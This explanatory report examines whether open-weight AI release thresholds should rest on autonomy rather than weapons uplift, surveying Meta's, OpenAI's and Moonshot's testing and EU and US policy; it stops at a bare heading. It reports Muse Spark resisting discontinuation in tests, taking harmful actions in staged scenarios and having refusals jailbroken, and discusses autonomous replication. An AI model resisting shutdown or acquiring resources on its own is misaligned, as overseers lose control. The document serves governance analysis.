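# Open-weight release thresholds based on autonomy rather than weapons uplift

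## What is an open-weight release, and what is a release threshold?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A release threshold is a test result above which a developer keeps the weights private, or publishes them only under conditions. Most current thresholds concern uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person, beyond the tools they already have, to do a harmful task such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A threshold could instead concern autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human help. An autonomous model might obtain money and computing power and keep itself running with nobody in charge.

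### Weights, downloads and recall

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds to an input. They hold what the model learned in training, and a large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), puts published weights at the centre of the debate on openness because they let other people reuse, modify or adapt a model. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

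Developers of the strongest models mostly sell access instead. The weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users send requests and get answers. Since every request passes through those machines, the developer can watch for misuse, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), close a user's account, repair a safeguard after someone finds a way around it, and take the model offline.

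A downloaded copy runs outside all of this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledges that this is much of the appeal. Users can run the model privately, without sending data back to the provider. They can adapt it to their own tasks, pay only for the computing, and build on a model that no provider can alter or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, said in its 2024 report that open weights also bring less wealthy groups into AI research and reduce the market power of a few large developers.

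In exchange, the developer permanently gives up the ability to monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model, because people can copy the files and pass them on to private systems that nobody oversees. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, carries over to downloaded copies, but AISI notes that someone who holds the weights can often reverse it easily. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a similar point about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model may resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) better than other Chinese open models, but users who host it themselves can circumvent its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI needed only a few repeat attempts to get past the refusals.

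Removable safeguards may still be worth having. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents an economic model of release decisions in which skilled attackers strip the safeguards and gain exactly what an unrestricted release would have given them, but the safeguards deter some casual misusers. Commey also adds a separate one-time cost for open release, on top of ordinary misuse, because nobody can recall copied parameters. Counting this separately seems right, because a company that has published the weights can't correct a misjudgment the next day, as it could if it only hosted the model.

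Two partial controls remain after a model's weights are published. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers even though the developer cannot. Developers can also attach a licence. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model released in July 2026, has a licence that permits use, modification and distribution but, according to TechInformed, requires qualifying businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. Neither control stops someone who runs the model on their own hardware and ignores the licence.

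### How a threshold works

An invented rule about cyberattacks, with a real test and real scores, shows the steps.

1. The developer names a harm. Here, someone with no hacking skill uses the model to take over a small company's network.
2. The developer works out which abilities the harm requires. The model would have to find weaknesses in software, use them to move from one machine to the next, and stick to a plan for hours.
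3. Evaluators test for those abilities. AISI has a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.
4. The developer compares the result with a cutoff fixed beforehand. Suppose the cutoff is a complete attack in at least half of ten runs.
5. The developer acts on the comparison, publishing the weights if the score is below the cutoff and holding them back if it is not.

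Kimi K3 would pass under this rule. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten runs. The most capable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten runs, so their developers could not publish their weights. If the cutoff were a single complete attack, Kimi K3 would fail too. The test can't determine which cutoff is right, because that depends on how much harm a society will accept in return for the benefits of release.

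Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At the 95% confidence level, one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with anything from roughly 26% to 88%. A model near the cutoff could land on either side by luck. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no active defenders and attackers face no penalty for setting off alarms.

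Once a model's weights are published, other people can keep training it after testing ends, a difficulty that hosted models mostly avoid. In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is its earlier model Kimi K3 with much more training. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the extra training raised the model's score on the company's own benchmark of long coding tasks from about 56% to 61%. Outsiders with enough computing power can train the published weights in the same way. Careful evaluators therefore try adversarial fine-tuning before a release, which means they remove the safeguards or strengthen the dangerous ability themselves and score the result.

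The last step can allow for more outcomes than yes or no. CFG proposes a tiered approach, in which evaluators assess the risk of an open-weight model at a given level of capability, then decide whether release is safe under current conditions or what further safeguards it would need. The same score could therefore justify withholding a model this year and releasing it later, once defences have improved.

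### Building, hosting and publishing

Developers can set separate thresholds for building a model, offering it as a service, and publishing its weights. A threshold for building governs whether training continues and how tightly the company guards the weights, since even an unreleased model could be stolen or misbehave in the company's own systems. A threshold for offering a service can take account of everything the provider controls. Suppose a model can explain a dangerous laboratory technique, but classifiers catch nearly all such requests and the provider bans the people who send them. The service might be acceptable, but publishing the weights might not be, because a threshold for publication has to assume that the classifiers are gone and that users can remove the refusals.

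Some developers already treat open-weight releases differently from hosted ones. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026 and published weights from the same family, as Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, explains that the open version had additional safety training because it would have to withstand misuse without a hosted system's guardrails. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Both companies took these precautions against misuse by people.

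### Uplift tests and autonomy tests

An uplift test measures what a person can do with the model. An evaluator might recruit forty biology students and ask each of them to plan how to grow a harmless virus. Half could use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The uplift is the difference in quality between the two groups' plans.

An autonomy test measures what the model can do with no person involved. An evaluator might place the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns so that it can act as an agent. The agent gets an account holding $100, a server with a week left on its lease, and an instruction to keep running. After a month with no human intervention, the evaluator checks whether the agent is still running and, if so, how it paid to stay running.

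A model can provide a great deal of weapons uplift with very little autonomy, or the reverse. For example, a model could teach virology well but lose track of any task after an hour, while an agent that could run an online shop for months might know nothing useful about viruses.

Cyberattack tests fall somewhere between tests of autonomy and tests of weapons uplift. In "The Last Ones", the model plans and carries out the attack by itself, which takes autonomy, but people choose the target and provide the first foothold in the network. UK AISI and CAISI include these conditions in their conclusion that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended systems "when directed to do so and given initial network access". The scores also combine hacking skill with the ability to keep a long plan going. When a model stalls partway through, AISI cannot tell from its progress alone which of the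 two it lacked. A developer therefore could not set an autonomy threshold from these results alone.

### Two releases from 2026

Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing, opened Kimi K3 to users as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with a few hard disks can store it, but running it is harder. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. The recommendation is about efficiency, so a smaller system might also work, more slowly, but for now many people who are allowed to run the model under its licence don't have the hardware to do so.

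Moonshot advertises Kimi K3's independence. In one 48-hour run without human help, the model designed, optimised and verified a small computer chip in simulation. The company also lists "excessive proactiveness" among its limitations. When Kimi K3 meets a minor problem or an unclear instruction, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. This limitation concerns the model's propensity (what it tends to do) rather than its capability (what it can do). Moonshot advises users to write stricter limits into the model's instructions, but with open weights, whoever runs a copy decides whether to do so.

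Muse Spark Open is smaller, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for coding and agentic work that excels at long tasks, and reports that it met the company's own thresholds for release. Meta trained it to browse the web, operate a computer and coordinate subagents, which are other agents that do parts of a job. It runs on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, whereas the developer of a model released three months earlier suggested 64 accelerators. Where a model can run matters much more for autonomy than for most weapons tests, because an agent that needs a data centre can run in few places.

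Newer open models have already overtaken both. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon (2026) released Ergo, another open-weight model for agentic work, on 1 December. In Amazon's own comparison, Ergo scored 74.2% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, against 56.6% for Muse Spark Open.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models indicates how soon an ability that first appears in a hosted service will be downloadable. It also matters for marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models perform like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

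The estimate uses cyber tasks. On 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February 2026. On the simulated networks, which require sustained independent work, it matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats this longer gap as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than exercises, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on a different index and a newer open model, GLM-5.3.

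Broader measures give shorter gaps. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, found an average lag of four months on its general capability index in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the day the matching open model's weights became public. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Amazon Ergo. These comparisons cover only models the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

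Mozilla's estimate of the lag between open and closed models comes closest to measuring autonomy. It is based on time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Mozilla found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model could manage twelve hours of work, the best open one could manage about seven. However, task length is only one part of autonomy, and a seven-hour horizon doesn't show whether a model could earn money or keep itself running.

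## What do AI companies test before releasing weights?

Before publishing a model's weights, AI companies mainly test whether the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Meta is a useful example because it publishes its rules, kept one model's weights private in April 2026, and released the weights of a successor six months later. Its rules also cover some parts of autonomy, such as doing software work unaided, but set no limit on a model's ability to obtain money or copy itself.

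### How Meta rates a model

Meta's first framework for advanced models, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026, added loss of control. Meta uses this term for a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, and cannot feasibly regain that ability.

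Meta's rules apply to "frontier" models. A model counts as frontier if Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, or if it is likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models elsewhere. A model also counts if it is probably as advanced as one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. Meta said in an April 2026 post that the same standards apply to open models, closed models, and models it offers to outside developers.

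To rate a model, Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome that meets its four criteria for inclusion and works backwards. One such outcome is the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta then describes a scenario that could lead to it, such as a small group carrying out complex laboratory work. It lists the abilities a model would need to help the group, including graduate-level biology and explaining technical material to non-experts, and tests the model for those abilities. It uses the results to give the model one of three ratings, which describe its risk before Meta adds safeguards.

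- **Moderate or lower.** The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. Meta may deploy it.
- **High.** Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that bring the remaining risk down to moderate or lower.
- **Critical.** Merely continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of deployment. Meta continues only if it can bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

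A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is the essential controlling factor. Suppose a skilled group could make a weapon in three years alone and in one year with a model's help. The model would probably contribute substantially, but it would not uniquely enable the weapon, because the group could have made it anyway. If the group could never have succeeded without the model, the model would uniquely enable the weapon.

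The 2025 framework relied mainly on the stronger term. Meta's switch to "substantially contribute" made it easier for a model to be rated high. Meta also softened the consequences, changing the instruction for high-rated models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and the one for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The new instructions are harder to apply to open weights, which lack most of a hosted service's safeguards.

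### Extra tests for open releases

Meta tries to measure the most a model could do, so it tests versions that don't refuse requests and gives agents a good scaffold and plenty of compute. If it is considering releasing the weights, Meta also trains the model further in the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. It requires the same test, called adversarial fine-tuning, for hosted models that customers can fine-tune.

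Meta makes a similar adjustment when it tests safeguards. It assumes that someone attacking a closed model can send requests and use the best available jailbreaks, and that someone attacking an open model can also change the model's behaviour by training it further.

The cyber rules are the most exact. Testers begin with simple exercises in which the model must break into a single poorly defended machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. Meta measures how often the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If that rate is below 75% in every category of exercise, the model's cyber rating is moderate or lower. This standard is strict because ten attempts give a weak model many chances to succeed. If all the exercises were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of attempts would reach 75% over ten attempts (1 − 0.87^10).

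A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating, and Meta doesn't deploy it until harder tests are complete. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model takes over at least one realistic corporate network within ten attempts without setting off any standard alarms. Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten runs on the UK institute's simulated network, but this doesn't show whether it would meet that criterion, because the network did not penalise attackers for triggering alarms.

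For an open release, Meta repeats the cyber assessment after fine-tuning. The same model could therefore receive a moderate rating as a hosted service and a high rating as a download.

Meta's biological rules depend more on refusals. In Meta's example of an acceptable result, a model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions that touch on making biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. These figures make sense for a service that also monitors its users, but they are much less informative about a downloaded model, because its new owner can train the refusals away. Meta tells its testers to assume that owners will try this, but it gives no figure for how much retraining the refusals must survive.

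### How the framework treats autonomy

Most of the autonomy tests fall under loss of control. Meta concentrates on preserving its ability to understand a model before deployment and oversee it afterwards, rather than trying to list every catastrophe that an uncontrolled AI could cause.

Meta's main autonomy test measures whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If a model fails this test and the other initial tests, Meta rates it moderate or lower for loss of control. If a model passes the main test, Meta runs harder ones, including a test of whether the model can do research typical of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta. Meta also looks for signs that AI progress as a whole is speeding up. One sign would be models reaching the top of new benchmarks within six months of publication, at least twice in 18 months, in several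 subjects.

Passing the two-hour task therefore gives Meta a reason to investigate a model, but Meta may still release it. Even when a model does well on the harder tests, Meta does more threat modelling before choosing between high and critical. In this area, Meta worries that AI might speed up research so much that new abilities appear faster than its staff can evaluate them. Such a speedup could happen in a company that never publishes weights, and an agent could support itself on rented servers without one.

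Other tests check whether a model can tell when people are testing or monitoring it and change its behaviour accordingly. Meta also measures propensity, or how a model tends to behave. Once a model passes the first checks, Meta's example limits require it to score at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often an agent takes harmful actions in staged situations. Because others can modify open weights, these scores describe only the copy that Meta tested.

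The framework covers resource acquisition and autonomous replication separately, under "emerging" outcomes. Meta describes an AI that gathers computing power, money or other resources to help achieve its objectives, possibly by replicating itself, and recognises that this could make the system impossible to contain. But Meta considers the available tests too immature to use, so a model can't receive a high rating on these grounds. It expects to need new kinds of evaluation, including monitoring how its own staff use models. That monitoring might catch an agent misbehaving inside Meta, but it can't track copies that other people have downloaded.

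The main framework does include two abilities that such an agent would need, under online fraud. Meta worries that AI could open and manage tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts, getting past identity checks with little human help. It also worries that AI could move money through chains of bank accounts, payment services and cryptocurrency wallets while evading money-laundering controls. Meta's concern here is criminal scam centres, and it promises to develop a test and a threshold for any ability that would remove a major obstacle for them.

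An agent with no person controlling it would also need accounts and a way to hold money, so Meta could reuse some of these tests, but it would need different thresholds. Meta counts fraud as catastrophic if it causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. An agent might need only a few hundred dollars a month to rent a server, so it could keep itself running while staying far below that threshold.

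Autonomy also appears in Meta's chemical and biological rules. The definition of critical risk there includes a model that could contribute to a weapons scenario before full deployment, and Meta names model autonomy as one way this might happen. Autonomy here is a second route to a weapon, so Meta is still trying to prevent the same harm.

Meta has no separate autonomy threshold for open weights, partly because it thinks loss of control is about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. By contrast, it expects weapons and cyber harms to come mostly from people who misuse a deployed model. An internal agent has some advantages over a downloaded one, such as access to research computers and unreleased models. However, Meta can shut down its own servers but not copies on other people's machines, so the form of release seems to matter a good deal for replication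 in particular.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta launched Muse Spark inside its own products in April 2026 but did not publish the weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Bloomberg that early training had revealed elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta's AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*.

The ratings fit this explanation. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 28 April, rates the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. The model performed well above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that it would contribute to a weapons scenario. After adding refusals, systems that detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users, Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.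 The cyber and loss-of-control ratings were moderate or lower even before safeguards.

These results could not have justified an open release. Meta didn't test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. Two of the three kinds of safeguard also depend on Meta running the service.

Withholding the weights may have prevented less harm than the high rating suggests. Meta ran the same tests of specific obstacles to a chemical or biological attack on three unnamed open models. The best of them scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark. The two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on chemical threats. The other two open models scored much lower throughout. So at least one downloadable model was already about as useful as Muse Spark for some of these tasks, although a few benchmark scores don't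 prove that the two were equally dangerous.

Meta gave two reasons for the low loss-of-control rating in April. First, it judged that Muse Spark could not sustain the long, creative technical work that might accelerate AI development. On MLE-bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions, Muse Spark scored 15.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0, though Meta noticed that Claude seemed to have memorized some of the winning solutions. The second reason was how the model tends to behave, but the evidence for this was less reassuring. In controlled tests, Muse Spark sometimes tried to preserve itself and resisted being discontinued. It took harmful actions in 47.7% of the Agentic Misalignment tests, just under the 50% limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

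In June, Meta released a version of Muse Spark called Contemplating inside its own assistant. Meta judged the existing safeguards adequate, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July, was a bigger change because outside developers could now connect the model to their own tools and scaffolds.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still rates chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cyber risk. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, the model's success rate on a single attempt had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%. Meta again judged that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower in both areas.

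Loss-of-control risk stayed at moderate or lower, even with developers building their own agents. The rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, a much larger change than in any of the main capability scores. This is good for users of the hosted model, but it also shows that a few months of training can greatly change a model's propensities, and outsiders can train open weights in the opposite direction. The July report no longer includes the April report's section on emerging outcomes under loss of control.

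Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had promised to release the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. They came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta said the model had met its release thresholds and that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement gives no rating for any risk area and doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning. In it, Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report soon.

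Meta released the weights without a full report, as Riley (2026) also noted in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Under version 2 of its framework, Meta is supposed to publish a report "in a timely manner" for each frontier release, and to update an existing report promptly when a closed model becomes open. Timing matters more for an open release than a hosted one because outside experts may find a mistake in the assessment only after Meta can no longer act on it.

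It is also unclear which rules Meta applied. The October announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but the April document has a different name. Meta may have kept the same thresholds or revised them.

Meta has publicly named one change to the model for the open release, additional safety training. If that explains the decision, Meta must believe that the new safeguards can survive retraining by determined users. Those users won't need to build their own training tools, because PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day the weights came out.

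A second possible explanation is that the comparison had changed. Meta counts existing AI models among the tools people already have, so the same Meta model provides less uplift as other developers release better models. A model too dangerous to publish in April could pass in October even if it were no safer. Meta hasn't said whether this happened, and only the detailed results could show how much each explanation contributed.

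Meta also seems to follow an informal rule of keeping its best model closed. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It then kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This rule gives Meta some time to observe a model before publishing anything similar. But it depends on a model's rank within the company, so the abilities Meta is willing to publish will keep rising as its best model improves.

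The framework may not cover small models. In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it trained to imitate Muse Spark. A copy of its model card, reposted by arpecious in *Optime 30B*, describes the model as "purpose-built for autonomous agentic tasks". A model of this size is unlikely to have needed 10^26 operations or to beat the leading systems in a risk area. Exempting it is probably reasonable for weapons uplift, but the case is weaker for autonomy because a small model is cheaper to run and can fit on many more machines.

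### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model could browse the web as it worked. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained versions with other open and closed models.

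The retrained gpt-oss models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high biological risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that gpt-oss would remain below the threshold even if a capable attacker retrained it.

This is a stronger test than checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and it directly addresses the main weakness of open weights. But the result depends on how hard the researchers tried. An attacker with better data, a better training method or a newer scaffold might get further, and attackers can keep working on a published model for years.

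OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning probably improved some of the skills an autonomous agent needs, because both versions learned to use tools over several steps and the cyber version worked as an agent. But the training did not target autonomy, and OpenAI did not train a version to earn money, rent servers or set up copies of itself. A low score on weapons and hacking tests can't rule out those abilities, because an agent could pay for its own computing through ordinary freelance work.

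The method would work fairly well for testing autonomy. Researchers could reward a model for completing long tasks without help, or for staying within a budget while running a small simulated business, and measure how much it improved. This would cost more than training on short exercises because each attempt takes longer and the model gets feedback less often.

### Other developers

Meta and OpenAI tested their own models before release. For the Chinese models from Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and DeepSeek, much of the evidence comes from the government hacking tests described earlier, which only partly measure autonomy.

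| Developer and model | Risk areas tested | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 (hosted) | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Two-hour software tasks lead to further tests; replication and resource acquisition are "emerging" |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | The "most severe risks", with no ratings by area in the announcement | Not described in the announcement |
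| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Adversarial fine-tuning for biology and cyber | Not a target of the fine-tuning, though the model used tools |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Cyber, by the UK and US institutes | Part of the hacking tests; Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness" |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | Cyber, by AISI; resistance to jailbreaks, by CAISI | Part of the hacking tests |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | Cyber, by AISI | Part of the hacking tests |

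The table omits other companies that publish weights, such as Google, Alibaba and Mistral, whose practices may differ. It also does not show everything the listed developers tested in private.

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by reducing the hacking data used in training, whereas Meta's extra safety training teaches a model to refuse requests. Moonshot's precaution suits open weights better because restoring a missing skill is often harder than removing a refusal.

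Removing autonomy in the same way would be difficult. A developer can leave out much of the material on attacking networks and still sell a good coding model. But customers want agents that can work for hours, recover from mistakes and use tools without help, so removing these abilities before publishing the weights would remove much of the reason to download the model.

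## Where do laws and policy proposals draw the line on open weights?

The main laws in the European Union, the United States and China set no level of autonomy above which a developer must keep a model's weights private. Most apply once training uses a certain amount of computing power, and they require the developer to assess risks or publish information. Several mention models that escape human control. A Chinese draft from October 2026 includes numerical limits on what an agent can do, but open releases can pass its requirements easily.

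| Rule | What triggers it | Open weights | Autonomy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Covered | One criterion among several | Assessment, safeguards and reporting; the Commission can seek a restriction |
| US export rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | More than 10^26 operations | Exempt | No role | Licence to export closed weights |
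| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Covered | Evading control counts if it could cause a catastrophe | Disclosure and incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Covered | Close to California's | Disclosure and incident reports, from 2027 |
| China, draft export controls | Size, rank or computing power of a model; test scores of an agent | Automatic licence for a new release; exempt once public | Numerical limits for planning, coordination and tool use | Export licence, with some bans |

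### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents, to write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 waives the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider has published the model's weights, architecture and usage information.

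The waiver does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", roughly meaning that its advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the Act's preamble, publishing a model makes it more transparent, so documentation matters less, but transparency is not enough to excuse a dangerous model from safety duties. A frontier release is therefore likely to lose the waiver, as Constantin noted about Muse Spark 1.3.

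The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude an open-weight model from the waiver if its licence requires certain commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence has a condition of this kind, so Moonshot probably couldn't use the waiver even if the model had no systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 42 billion active parameters, like Muse Spark Open, would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. It would need about 400 trillion to reach the 10^26 threshold in Meta's own framework and in the American state laws. Training operations are easy to count before anyone tests a model,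 but they are a rough guide to autonomy, since a small agent model like Muse Glimmer could stay well under the limit.

The Commission can also designate a model below the limit. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. Autonomy could therefore bring a small open model under the stricter rules. But the annex gives no score for autonomy, and the Commission must consider it alongside other criteria, such as the model's size and number of users.

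A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply. CFG reported that Mistral, a French developer of open models, had committed to the Code. Meta declined to sign it.

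Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control much as Meta does, and lists self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. It also lists abilities evaluators should consider, including operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and self-replicating. Under the Code, the way a developer releases a model can raise or lower the risk.

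For each of these risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and decide which tiers are acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model. A signatory could therefore adopt an autonomy threshold for open weights without a change in EU law. But each developer sets its own thresholds, so a competitor could sign the same Code and choose a much higher one.

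The Code is less useful after an open release. According to CFG, it encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Those users mostly have no duties under these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Turning an open model into a better agent takes far less computing power than that, and building a new scaffold for it takes no training.

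The Act doesn't automatically ban any release, but the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and can fine a provider that refuses. This would be a strong power over a hosted service. With open weights, though, the Commission would mostly need to use it before publication.

### US federal policy

The US government came closest to treating autonomy as a reason to control models with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by the serious security risks they could pose, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception or obfuscation. It required the Commerce Department to study the models in this class whose weights were widely available.

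NTIA, part of the department, published the result in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the open models of the time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It therefore recommended a three-step monitoring programme. The government would collect evidence about the capabilities, risks and benefits of open and closed models, compare it with agreed indicators of risk, and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to weights.

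NTIA's approach could have included autonomy, since the definition it used covered evasion of control. But NTIA left the cutoffs to later work, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In its last week, the Biden administration also issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt. US export law generally doesn't cover information that anyone can freely obtain, and the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

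The rule also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open model, because foreigners could already download something as good. Each major open release could have raised the level at which the controls on closed models began. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favours open models. It calls the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and recommends that the government support open models by improving access to computing power. The plan also directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and its examples are cyberattacks and weapons.

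The government has since shown that it can restrict a model quickly when a company still hosts it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive, sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, that required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could receive the Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. If the weights had been published, Anthropic could not have switched off the copies other people had downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

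### California and New York

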